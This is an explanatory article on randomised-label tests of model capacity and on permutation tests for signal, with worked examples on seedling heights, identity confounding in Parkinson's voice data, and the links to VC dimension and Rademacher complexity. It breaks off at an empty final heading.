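# Randomised-label tests of model capacity

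## What a randomised-label test is

A randomised-label test measures how much noise a predictive model can fit. The experimenter takes a data set of questions and answers, scrambles the answers so that they no longer relate to the questions, trains the model on the scrambled version, and checks how closely it reproduces those same scrambled answers. Since there is no real pattern to learn, any score above what the model could get by ignoring the questions comes from fitting noise. The test descends from the randomisation tests of classical statistics. It became widely known in machine learning after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used it to show that large image-recognition networks can fit random labels almost perfectly.

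People mostly run the test to find out how strongly a close fit suggests that a model has found a real regularity in its data. A model flexible enough to match anything would also fit closely. Randomising the labels removes the regularity, so any close fit that remains must come from the model's flexibility.

### The vocabulary

The models tested come from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which every example pairs an input with a target. The input is what the model receives, such as a photograph or the floor area of a flat. The target is what the model should predict, such as the word "dog" for the photograph or the rent for the flat. When the target is one of a fixed set of classes, like "dog", people usually call it a label.

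The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two, a slope and an intercept. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) ran several versions of the test on a network for reading handwritten digits that has 669,706 parameters.

Training means adjusting the model's parameters until the loss, a measure of how badly the predictions miss the targets, is small. For numerical targets the loss is usually squared error, the average of the squared differences between target and prediction. For labels it can be the error rate, which is the share of wrong answers, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. The examples used to adjust the parameters are the training data. Careful experimenters also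 set some examples aside, the held-out data, and look at them only after training, because the aim is nearly always to predict cases that the model has not seen.

A model can reach a low training loss by learning or by memorising. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses a working definition in which *learning* is the discovery of patterns in the training inputs that relate to what the labels mean, and *memorisation* is the discovery of patterns that do not. For example, a model that recognises dogs by their muzzles and floppy ears has learned something about dogs, while one that answers "dog" whenever it detects a smudge from the corner of one particular photograph has memorised that photograph. Both kinds of pattern lower the training loss, and the training procedure does not in itself favour either. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) points out that only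 held-out data reveal which kind a model relies on. The randomised-label test instead removes the patterns worth learning and measures how well the model can fit the training data without them.

### The procedure

1. Randomise the targets of the training examples once, and leave the inputs alone.
2. Keep the randomised targets fixed for the whole of training.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on them, with exactly the same recipe as for the real data.
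4. Record the loss on the training data at the end.
5. Work out the loss of the best constant answer on the same targets, and compare.
6. Repeat with other randomisations and other random starting points.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong in code. A network passes over its training data many times, and each example must keep the same random label throughout. If the labels were redrawn at every pass, the same picture of a dog might be labelled an airplane in one pass and a frog in the next, so the network would have nothing consistent to memorise and could do no better than guess. Fixed labels are just as meaningless, but the network can memorise them. Zhang and colleagues say their networks begin to fit random labels after a number of passes because the labels stay fixed. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) also generate the random labels once, at the start, in *Random Label Prediction Heads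 for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. In their rather different design, an extra output layer is trained to predict the random labels while the rest of the network trains on the real ones.

The recipe in step 3 includes everything the experimenter chose for the real data, such as the size of each adjustment, the length of training and any constraints on the model. If these were retuned for the noise, the result would describe a different training procedure. In *Testing for no effect in regression problems*, Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues (2023) refit the model for every shuffle of the targets and leave the tuning unchanged. The length of training can greatly affect the result. When Baygorrea and Gomes drew every label at random, their network reproduced half of the altered labels after about 34 passes through the data and 86% of them after 200, so a result from this test applies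 only to the length of training used.

Step 6 is there because chance affects the result through both the scrambling of the labels and the random numbers from which training starts. Baygorrea and Gomes control the two with separate seeds (a seed is the number that determines a computer's "random" choices). In a side experiment, they train on every combination of three scramblings and three starting points to separate the two effects. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, instead train 20 networks from different starting points on a single draw of random labels. This gives much information about the influence of the starting point, but can't show whether another draw would have been harder to fit.

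### The constant predictor and the noise fit

The natural baseline for the comparison in step 5 is a model that gives the same answer for every input. The best constant answer depends on the loss.

| Loss | Best constant answer | Loss of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of the targets | Variance of the targets |
| Error rate | Commonest class | Share of examples outside that class |
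| Log loss | The class frequencies, as probabilities | Entropy of the class frequencies |

If 70% of the pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, the best constant prediction under log loss gives every picture a 70% chance of being a cat. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction has an error rate of 90% and a log loss of ln 10, about 2.30.

The noise fit puts the model's loss on a scale set by this baseline:

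$$\text{noise fit} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's training loss on the randomised targets}}{\text{constant predictor's loss on the same targets}}$$

A value of 0 means that the model did no better than the constant, and 1 means that it reproduced every random target. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, computes the same ratio for ordinary targets under the name D². For squared error it is an old acquaintance. Write $t_i$ for the randomised targets, $\bar t$ for their mean and $f(x_i)$ for the model's predictions; the two averages share a factor of $1/n$, which cancels:

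$$\text{noise fit} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2} = R^2$$

R² here is the share of variance in the shuffled targets that the model explains on the training data. Ciszewski and colleagues take an R² closer to 1 to mean that the model has a greater ability to fit noise. A straight line fitted by least squares cannot have an R² below 0 on this data, because a flat line at the mean, which has an R² of 0, is one of the possible fits. If a neural network's R² is below 0, something has probably gone wrong in training.

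The same network can have different noise fits under different losses. Suppose it gives each random label a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the nine other classes. Its top guess always matches the label, so its noise fit by error rate is 1. Its log loss is 0.69, compared with the constant predictor's 2.30, so its noise fit by log loss is only 0.70. A noise fit should therefore be reported with the loss used to calculate it.

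### A worked example

The example dataset has eight seedlings. The input is the number of weeks since planting, and the target is the height in centimetres. The last row of the table lists the same eight heights in shuffled order.

| Weeks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real height | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Permuted height | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

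(The six-week seedling has kept its own height by chance. That is fine, for a reason that comes up below.)

The example compares three models. The constant predictor predicts the mean height, 5.5, for every seedling. The straight line is the least-squares fit. The lookup table stores all eight pairs and returns the stored height for a given age.

| Model | Training error, real heights | Training R², real heights | Training error, permuted heights | Noise fit |
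|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.49 | 0.91 | 4.49 | 0.15 |
| Lookup table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lookup table scores perfectly on both the real and the shuffled heights, so its perfect score on the real ones is no evidence that seedlings grow with age. The line does far better on the real heights than on the shuffled ones. Its score on the shuffled heights is still above zero, because eight shuffled numbers nearly always have a slight upward or downward trend, and the line fits it. That trend is noise, though "memorisation" is too strong a word for fitting it.

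The noise fit depends on the shuffle. With the heights in the order 6, 3, 9, 2, 7, 5, 8, 4, the line's noise fit is 0.002. The average over all 40,320 possible orders is one seventh, or 0.14, and in two of them (steadily rising and steadily falling) the fit is exactly 1. Flexible models can vary just as much on tiny samples. Ciszewski and colleagues drew ten samples of ten points each from a known curved relationship with very little noise, fitted a neural network, and shuffled each sample 200 times. In five of the ten samples, at least one shuffle gave a higher training R² than the true pairing did. P-values are used to judge whether a fit to real targets stands out from such a spread. A measurement of capacity should average over several shuffles.

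### Why the test uses the training data

A randomised-label test measures a model's performance on the data it trained on, although held-out data are the standard check elsewhere. To see what would happen with held-out data, suppose new seedlings arrive, spread evenly over the same eight ages, and their heights are again random, with each height from 2 to 9 equally likely at every age.

The constant answer of 5.5 has an expected squared error of 5.25, the variance of the heights. For a new height $T$ and a stored height $s$, the lookup table's expected error is

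$$\mathbb{E}\,(T - s)^2 = 5.25 + (s - 5.5)^2,$$

and the second term, averaged over the eight stored heights, is another 5.25. The total is 10.5, twice the constant's error. Nothing here depends on seedlings. Two independent draws from the same distribution differ, in mean square, by twice its variance, while the mean misses a single draw by the variance once. The lookup table answers one random number with another, and it would have done better to keep quiet and say 5.5.

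The line's error on the new seedlings is 6.01, between those of the mean and the lookup table. This is 0.76 higher than the mean's error, whereas on the training data the line's error was 0.76 lower because it followed the accidental tilt. For the lookup table, both differences are 5.25. The differences match exactly only because the new seedlings have the same ages as the old ones and 5.5 happens to be the true mean, but for squared error in general, fitting noise makes a model's predictions for new cases worse.

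Error rate penalises a lookup table less than log loss does. With ten equally common classes and random labels, a lookup table and a constant prediction are each right one time in ten. With a 70–30 split, the constant is right 70% of the time and the lookup table only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Attri and Guth observed something similar in real networks trained on the same set of random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images their accuracy stayed near chance while they grew more confident and increasingly disagreed with one another. Log loss heavily penalises confident predictions that are so often wrong.

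The training loss on random targets measures how much arbitrary data the model can fit. The held-out score measures how well the model predicts new cases, and with random targets it is expected in advance to be no better than chance. The held-out score is still worth computing as a check on the experimenter's work, because a result clearly different from chance means that the "random" targets carry information after all.

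### Kinds of randomisation

The seedling targets were permuted, meaning that the original values were shuffled among the examples. The constant predictor's loss depends only on the collection of targets, not on which example has which, so permuting them cannot change it. In the table above it is 5.25 on both sides. Random labels in the stricter sense are fresh draws, usually with every class equally likely, and these can shift the baseline. The shift is small for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Baygorrea and Gomes use. It has 60,000 training images, with between 5,421 and 6,742 for each digit, so the best constant predictor is right on 11.2% of permuted labels and about 10% of redrawn ones.

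Permuting the labels and redrawing them with a fair coin give very different results in a medical data set where 90% of the patients are healthy. A model that gets 90% of permuted labels right has a noise fit of 0, because always predicting "healthy" does just as well. With redrawn labels, that constant prediction would be right only about half the time, so the same 90% would mean a noise fit of 0.8. Fresh draws have the advantage that the labels are independent of one another. Permuted labels are not quite independent, because anyone who knows seven of the eight heights can work out the last.

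Redrawing and permuting labels both leave some examples with their original label. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) deliberately keeps these among the permuted examples. When Baygorrea and Gomes instead forced every label to be wrong, the network's accuracy on new digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from blind guessing. A label that is always wrong gives information about the correct one ("this is not a 7"), and the network had learned from it. The network also fitted 96% of the always-wrong labels, compared with 86% of redrawn and 88% of permuted ones, so forcing every label to be wrong would have overstated how much noise the network can hold.

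In a test with partly corrupted labels, the experimenter gives each label some probability of being replaced by a random one. With ten classes and a probability of one half, only 45% of the labels change. The overall training loss then mixes signal and noise, and it measures the fit to noise only if the altered examples are scored separately. The design is better suited to studying the order in which a network learns. Stephenson and colleagues permuted half the labels in a set of small photographs and found that, before the network memorised the false labels, it gave many of the mislabelled pictures their correct labels.

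Finally, an experimenter can keep the labels and randomise the inputs, for example by replacing each photograph with random pixels. This breaks the link between input and label just as thoroughly, provided that the noise is different for every image. If the experimenter instead rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way, as Zhang and colleagues do in one variant, the link survives and the model can still learn it. Randomising the inputs also changes what the model has to tell apart. Attri and Guth found that networks generally had to be wider to fit random pixels than to fit random labels on real photographs, so a noise fit measured on random pixels is a poor substitute for one measured on the inputs that the model will be used on.

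## Testing for signal and testing for capacity

Researchers shuffle targets to test either a model's capacity or whether the data contain signal. The randomised-label test measures capacity, which is how much noise a model can fit under a given training procedure. A permutation test checks for signal, which means that the inputs carry some information about the real targets. The two tests are easy to confuse because their code is almost the same, but neither result can be inferred from the other.

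### How a permutation test works

A permutation test starts from a null hypothesis, the possibility that the experimenter hopes to rule out. In this case, the null hypothesis is that the inputs and targets are independent. If the heights of the eight seedlings were unrelated to their ages, every order of the heights would be equally likely, and the observed order should not stand out.

To find out whether it does, the experimenter scores the model on the real data, shuffles the targets *m* times, and refits and rescores the model after each shuffle. If *b* of the shuffles score at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

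$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}.$$

The p-value is the probability of scoring at least as well as the model did on the real labels if the null hypothesis is true. When none of 99 shuffles matches the real score, p is 1/100, or 0.01. With 19 shuffles, p can't go below 0.05, which matters when each shuffle requires retraining a neural network.

The reasoning behind the formula goes as follows:

1. Under the null hypothesis, the inputs and targets are independent.
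2. The examples are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every order that the shuffling can produce was as likely to occur as the real one.
3. The experimenter treats the real and shuffled targets alike, and so fits the model afresh each time.
4. The real score is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the *m* + 1 scores, and its chance of landing in the top *b* + 1 is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *m*).

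A small p-value suggests that at least one of the first three statements is false. The experimenter can conclude that it is the null hypothesis only after making sure that exchangeability and equal treatment hold.

Many people leave out the ones and report *b*/*m*. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what this costs. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, it raises a false alarm in 9.5% of the cases where there is no signal. In a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero by luck, and no correction for multiple testing can rescue a zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives another way to see the remedy: count the real order as one of the shuffles, and the plain proportion is right. (Random shuffles can repeat one another, which makes the formula very slightly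 too cautious.)

There are few enough seedlings to test every order of their heights. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 46 (including the real one) give the straight line an R² of at least 0.91, its value on the real heights, so p is 46/40,320, or about 0.001.

### Fisher, Pitman and a quarrel over names

Phipson and Smyth trace the permutation test to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 assumed that the experimenter would go through every possible permutation. E. J. G. Pitman developed the method for differences between groups, correlation and the analysis of variance in three papers of 1937 and 1938, titled *Significance Tests Which May Be Applied to Samples from Any Populations*. In 1957, Meyer Dwass examined the use of a random selection of permutations.

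Statisticians use the names "permutation test" and "randomisation test" inconsistently, sometimes for the same thing. Hemerik and Goeman (2020), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, side with those who distinguish the two, and illustrate the difference with two of Fisher's examples. In the first, a lady tastes eight cups of tea and must pick out the four into which the milk was poured first. The experimenter has put the cups in random order, so a lady who can't taste the difference has one chance in 70 of getting all four right, however she guesses. This is a randomisation test, and the random ordering guarantees that it is valid. In the second example, Fisher compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nationality wasn't randomly assigned, so shuffling the nationality labels is valid only on the assumption that, under the null hypothesis, all 200 heights are independent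 draws from one population. Hemerik and Goeman reserve the name "permutation test" for this case.

They also point out that the set of shuffles used in a permutation test must include leaving everything in place, a way to reverse each shuffle, and the result of doing any two shuffles in succession. Some geneticists used only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of the patients into the control group and half of the controls into the patient group. This gives far too many false alarms, because each new group contains equal shares of the two old ones. Any accidental difference between the old groups cancels out, so the shuffled differences are smaller than chance alone would make them.

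In most machine learning data sets, as with the Englishmen and Frenchmen, the labels were not assigned at random. For example, no one randomly chose which patients would fall ill. Exchangeability is therefore an assumption about how the data arose, and it can be wrong.

### Why the score must come from held-out data

The training score worked for the straight line because a line can't fit most orders of the heights well. The lookup table fits every order perfectly, so *b* equals *m* and p equals 1, even though the seedlings do grow with age. The same happens with any model that interpolates, meaning it fits every training target exactly. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003) faced this problem in *Permutation Tests for Classification*. Their brain scans and gene measurements had thousands of inputs per patient but only tens of patients, so the training error was always zero. They used the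 error on left-out examples instead, as Golland and Fischl had done in a study of medical scans.

The same fix works for the lookup table once it has a rule for ages it has not stored. For example, it can predict the average of the heights stored for the ages on either side, or use the one neighbouring height at the ends of the range. If we leave out each seedling in turn, predict its height from the other seven, and average the squared errors, we get 1.78 for the real heights and an average of 9.75 over all 40,320 orders. The test therefore detects the signal again, even though the table can still memorise any set of heights.

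*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this form of the test for classifiers in general. Computational biologists were already using it widely by then.

Training a classifier is an indirect way to test whether two groups differ, since a statistician could compare their inputs directly. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) compares a linear classifier with the best possible test when the inputs are normally distributed. The number of examples needed grows at the same rate for both, but with a worse constant for the classifier. When the difference between the groups is faint, the paper's formulas imply that the classifier needs about two and a half times as many examples, which is a much bigger problem with 50 patients than with a million photographs.

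### Four combinations

Signal and capacity can occur in any combination. The table uses the same real and permuted heights as the earlier worked example and adds the errors on left-out data.

| | Low noise fit: straight line (0.14 on average) | High noise fit: lookup table (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present: real heights | Training error 0.49, left-out error 0.75 | Training error 0, left-out error 1.78 |
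| Signal absent: permuted heights | Training error 4.49, left-out error 6.65 | Training error 0, left-out error 8.59 |

The left-out error averages 8.19 for the line and 9.75 for the lookup table over all possible orders of the heights, so neither model's error on the permuted heights is unusual.

Mukherjee and colleagues report real examples of the cases in the right-hand column. They trained linear classifiers on the activity of 7,129 genes. With so many inputs and only about 30 training samples, such a classifier can separate almost any labelling. The classifier for two types of leukaemia misclassified 5% of the left-out samples (p = 0.001), while the one for survival of lymphoma patients misclassified 47% (p = 0.47). Capacity was practically the same in both studies, but only the leukaemia data showed a signal.

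The p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the signal, so it does not measure how strong the signal is. In a comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, Mukherjee and colleagues' classifier had an error of about 29% whether they tested it on 10, 20 or 40 people at a time, while p fell from 0.19 to 0.08 to 0.03. In *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017) ran 2,331 combinations of classifier and data set. In 182 of them, the classifier had found a real signal, with a p-value below 0.045, but still classified poorly, with an F-score (a common measure of classification quality, from 0 to 1) below 0.5.

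One batch of shuffles can serve both tests if the experimenter saves two numbers from each refit. The training loss on the shuffled targets measures how well the model fits noise, and the held-out score goes into the permutation test. Mukherjee and colleagues remark that the distribution of shuffled scores also reflects how expressive the classifier is. This is clearest for training scores, since held-out accuracy should centre on chance. Even so, Golland, Liang and colleagues found in *Permutation Tests for Classification* (2005) that a Rademacher average, which measures how well the best model in a class can match random plus-or-minus-one labels, controls how tightly the shuffled results cluster.

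### Refitting the whole pipeline

Equal treatment covers everything that the experimenter did with the real targets, and fitting the final model is often the last of many steps. Suppose a researcher picks the 20 genes out of 7,000 that best match the diagnoses of all the patients, then cross-validates a classifier on those 20. The held-out patients have already helped to choose the genes, so the score is too good. If the researcher now shuffles the diagnoses but keeps the 20 genes, the shuffled scores get no such help, and pure noise can look highly significant. Choosing the genes again after every shuffle gives the shuffled scores the same unfair advantage and makes the comparison fair. (Chemists met this problem early, when they shuffled targets to check models with selected variables.)

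The two tests require different approaches to tuning. A capacity test keeps the settings chosen for the real data. In a permutation test, if the researcher tried 50 settings and reported the best held-out score, each shuffle needs its own search through the same 50. Steps that never use the targets, such as rescaling the inputs, need to run only once.

### When a classifier recognises the patient

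Exchangeability most often fails because the data come in groups. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) studied phone recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 age-matched men without it, with at least 100 recordings from each man. They split the recordings at random into training and test halves and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 13 voice features. Its AUC on the test half was 0.952. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random recording from a patient above a random recording from a healthy man, and guessing gives 0.5.

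However, both halves contained recordings of every man. The forest could therefore do well by identifying each man from his voice and giving the diagnosis it had learned for him, which would be useless for diagnosing anyone new. Chaibub Neto and colleagues call this identity confounding.

An ordinary shuffle does not reveal the problem. If each recording is labelled independently, one man's recordings carry a mixture of "ill" and "healthy", and recognising him no longer helps predict the label. The shuffled AUCs fall to around 0.5, so the real AUC of 0.952 looks like overwhelming evidence. The test correctly detects that recordings and labels are not independent, but the dependence may have nothing to do with Parkinson's disease. The recordings were not exchangeable, because a man either has the disease or does not, and his recordings could never have had mixed labels in reality.

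Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead used a restricted shuffle, in which they shuffled the diagnoses among the men and gave all of a man's recordings his new label. The forest could still predict the labels by recognising each man's voice, but the labels no longer had any link to the disease. The median AUC over 10,000 such shuffles was 0.954, and the p-value for the real labels was 0.58. By this test, the forest had learned who was speaking and nothing about Parkinson's. In data from the same men tapping on the phone's screen, the p-value was 0.014, so there the forest did detect the disease as well as the person.

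A simpler precaution is to put all of each person's recordings in the same half of the data. In an earlier exchange, Little and colleagues had objected that this can leave the classifier with too few kinds of people to learn from, so its score could drop even if it had not been recognising individuals. The objection has some force for the tapping data, where the p-value rose to 0.055 when the researchers divided the data by person, and results improved with 290 participants. It doesn't explain the voice results, because the random forest still failed to detect the disease in new people when there were 240 participants. When the researchers divided the recordings at random, its AUC fell as the number of participants grew, as one would expect if it was identifying individuals rather than the disease.

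Shuffling by person assumes that the people are exchangeable. In the full study the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients, so without matching by age the test could have detected signs of ageing. Another remedy is to shuffle only among people of similar age, or to swap labels only within matched pairs. These restrictions sharply reduce the number of possible shuffles. 22 men can be divided into two groups of 11 in 705,432 ways, but swaps within 11 pairs allow only 2,048.

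Restricted shuffles can also test whether a classifier uses the relations between inputs. In their second test, Ojala and Garriga shuffle the values of each input separately among examples of the same class. This preserves each input's relation to the label but breaks the inputs' relations to one another.

### A proof by contradiction for classifiers

In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) propose the group-wise shuffle as a general check on biomedical classifiers. They point to studies that report nearly perfect accuracy on thousands of cells or spectra taken from only tens of patients or bacterial strains, which they call buckets. Their procedure shuffles the labels among the buckets, retrains and retests the classifier each time, and reports the share of labellings on which the classifier does at least as well as on the real one. They describe this as a proof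 by contradiction, which assumes that the labels mean nothing and checks whether the real accuracy would then be surprising. Chaibub Neto and colleagues had published essentially the same test nine years earlier, in a paper that *Beyond Perfect Scores* doesn't cite.

Their best demonstration uses handwritten digits. They call the digits 0 to 4 "treated" and 5 to 9 "untreated", with each digit as a bucket, and a small image-recognition network separates the two sets with 98.5% accuracy. The p-value is 0.908, because the network does about as well with any other division of the ten digits. When they also rotate the "treated" digits by 10 degrees, p drops to 0.008, which is close to the lowest possible value. There are 252 ways to choose five digits out of ten, and swapping the names "treated" and "untreated" gives essentially the same task, so a perfect cue will usually tie with its swapped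 version and give a p-value of 2/252.

The 98.5% is real, though, and the network would do just as well on new pictures of the same ten digits. But it has no basis for classifying an eleventh symbol. A high p-value therefore discredits a diagnostic test, which will always be used on new patients, but is harmless for a system that will only be given the buckets it trained on.

A model that can recognise buckets will succeed on shuffled labels even if it has also learned the disease, so Wadduwage and colleagues go too far when they say that a trustworthy model should fail on them. In one of Chaibub Neto and colleagues' simulations, the shuffled scores were well above chance and the disease effect still stood out clearly. High shuffled scores do make the test less sensitive, because they leave little room for the real labels to score higher. This may be why a second network in the digit experiment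 gave erratic results: p was 0.004 for a rotation of 30 degrees and 0.336 for 45. Wadduwage and colleagues suspect that this network is poorly suited to the cue. Keeping whole buckets out of training would bring the shuffled scores back to chance and leave more room for a difference.

Their null hypothesis is that image and label are independent given the bucket. For ordinary data this is always true, because each bucket has only one label. It becomes a substantive hypothesis in an experiment that assigns labels at random, where it means that a bucket's images would have looked the same under the other label. Drug resistance in bacteria isn't assigned at random, so the test has to assume that the strains are exchangeable, as Fisher did with his Englishmen and Frenchmen. Strains that share ancestors may not be exchangeable.

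The method takes a lot of computation. Wadduwage and colleagues reduce it by first training part of the network without labels, which they need to do only once. For one set of bacterial images, this cut the computing time from nearly 11 hours to under 24 minutes. But the quicker procedure tested a different model, with an accuracy of 72% instead of 80% and a p-value of 0.31 instead of 0.61.

The number of buckets sets a harder limit on how small the p-value can be. In one experiment, Wadduwage and colleagues tried to tell resistant from susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus* by the light the bacteria scatter. Three models reached accuracies of 70% to 80%, with p-values from 0.8 to 1, and the researchers conclude that the spectra contain no sign of resistance. The p-values show that the accuracies are unimpressive, but the buckets were two resistant and three susceptible strains, which allow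 only ten labellings, so even a flawless detector could not have achieved a p-value below 0.1. One more strain of each kind would have allowed 35 labellings and a smallest p-value of 0.029.

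## Capacity defined by the fit to random labels

Fitting a model to random labels measures its capacity by experiment. Learning theorists had already defined capacity mathematically, as a property of a class of prediction rules. A model's class contains one rule for each setting of its parameters. For example, all straight lines form a class, as do all the functions that a network of a given design can compute. The definitions are simplest with two labels, written +1 and −1.

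### Shattering and the VC dimension

There are $2^n$ ways to label *n* inputs with two labels. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every one of these labellings, it contains a rule that reproduces the labelling without error. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that it can shatter. If $\mathcal H_C$ stands for the labellings of a set *C* that rules in the class $\mathcal H$ can produce, then

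$$\text{VCdim}(\mathcal H) = \max\{\,|C| : |\mathcal H_C| = 2^{|C|}\,\},$$

and the dimension is infinite if there is no largest set.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) works out the VC dimension of several classes of rules. Threshold rules on a line give +1 to everything left of a cut-off and −1 to everything right of it. They can give a single point either label, but given two points, they can never label the left one −1 and the right one +1, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that give +1 inside an interval have dimension 2, and rules that give +1 inside an upright rectangle in the plane have dimension 4. The dimension equals the number of parameters in these examples, but this doesn't always hold. For example, a class of rules based on a sine wave, with the frequency as its only parameter, has infinite VC dimension.

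Shattering makes learning impossible. If a class shatters 2*m* points and the learner has seen the labels of *m* of them, the class can still fit any labelling of the other *m*. *Understanding Machine Learning* summarises the problem: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." But if the VC dimension is finite, enough data will make the training error close to the error on new examples.

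The VC dimension is a crude measure, though. A class that can produce 1,023 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points does not shatter them. The dimension also depends on the most favourable set of inputs, which may look nothing like the experimenter's data.

### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity is a graded measure, and it uses the actual inputs. Toss a fair coin for each of the *n* inputs to get random labels $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, each +1 or −1. Find the rule in the class that agrees with them best, and record the average of the products $\sigma_i h(x_i)$. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the mean of this best agreement over all possible coin tosses:

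$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{h \in \mathcal H} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

If an infinite class has no best rule, the least upper bound replaces the maximum. The complexity is called "empirical" because the inputs are fixed. Averaging it over samples of inputs gives the Rademacher complexity, $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$.

The link to the randomised-label test takes one line of algebra, which Schapire and Shi (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, set out. Each product is +1 when the rule matches the random label and −1 when it misses. A rule that misses a share *e* of the labels therefore has an average product of (1 − *e*) − *e*, or 1 − 2*e*, and the best agreement belongs to the rule with the fewest errors:

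$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\,1 - 2 \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \text{error}_\sigma(h)\right]$$

This is the result of a randomised-label test with two labels and perfect training, averaged over every possible labelling. It is 0 for a class with only one rule, because that rule is right half the time on average. It is 1 exactly when the class shatters the sample.

When half of the labels are +1, the best constant predictor has an error rate of one half, and the noise fit by error rate is also 1 − 2*e*. The two measures differ when the labels are unbalanced, because the noise fit counts only a model's improvement over the best constant predictor.

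### Four points on a line

Four points have 16 labellings, few enough to list. The table gives the best agreement that each of three classes can reach, where every unavoidable error lowers the agreement by 0.5. The constants are "always +1" and "always −1", the threshold rules may have +1 on either side of the cut-off, and the lookup table can store any label for each point.

| Labelling (and its opposite) | Number of labellings | Two constants | Thresholds | Lookup table |
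|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++++ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +++−, −+++ | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ++−+, +−++ | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ++−− | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +−+−, +−−+ | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 16 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |

The constants ignore the inputs and still score 0.375. Four coin tosses split evenly in only six of the 16 possible outcomes, and in the other ten, one of the two constants matches most of the labels. A constant chosen before the tosses would score 0 on average. The advantage of choosing afterwards shrinks as the sample grows, to 0.08 with 100 points and 0.008 with 10,000, but in a small sample it is a large part of any model's fit to noise. Using only the six evenly split labellings removes this advantage, and the average fit is then 0 for the constants, 0.67 for the thresholds and 1 for the lookup table.

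Threshold rules with +1 always on the left score 0.59. They have the same VC dimension as the pair of constants, 1, so the score measures a difference in capacity that the VC dimension does not. The score also depends on the positions of the points. If all four were at the same place, the lookup table would have to give them all the same label, and its score would drop to 0.375.

Published values come on two scales. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, double the average, so it runs from 0 to 2. They also take the absolute value of the agreement, so a rule that gets every label wrong counts as much as one that gets every label right. The absolute value changes nothing if the class contains the opposite of each of its rules, as *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision* (2025) notes. All three classes in the table meet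 this condition. For the one-directional thresholds, however, it raises the value from 0.59 to 0.75. The values below are all on the scale from 0 to 1.

### The generalisation bound

Rademacher complexity became a standard tool because it limits how misleading the training error can be. Suppose that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and call the probability of misclassifying a new draw the true error. Bartlett and Mendelson state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

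$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It isn't obvious why a class's fit to meaningless labels should say anything about real ones. The proof, which Schapire and Shi sketch, goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a second sample of the same size, and let the error on it stand in for the true error.
2. Pair up the examples of the two samples, and swap each pair or leave it alone according to a coin toss. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the swaps make no difference to the probabilities.
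3. Each swap reverses the sign of one term in the difference between the two error rates. The largest difference that any rule can show is therefore limited by how well the class can match random signs.
4. Changing a single example moves the largest gap by at most 1/*n*, so an unlucky sample can't do much harm. The square root allows for it.

For one-directional thresholds on 1,000 different points, the complexity is about 0.05, and the square-root term is 0.04 at 95% confidence. So a threshold that misclassifies 10% of the training examples will very probably misclassify at most 19% of new ones, whatever the real labels are. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that an experimenter who has only the empirical complexity can use that instead, with a slightly looser bound.

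When the complexity is close to 1, the bound is uninformative because it allows the true error to exceed the training error by 100 percentage points, the largest gap possible. Even with a complexity of 0.5, the bound can't rule out that a classifier does no better than coin-tossing on new data. Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1 for their image networks, since these fit random labels almost perfectly. The networks may still do well on new images, but this bound can't show that they will.

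### The best rule and the trained one

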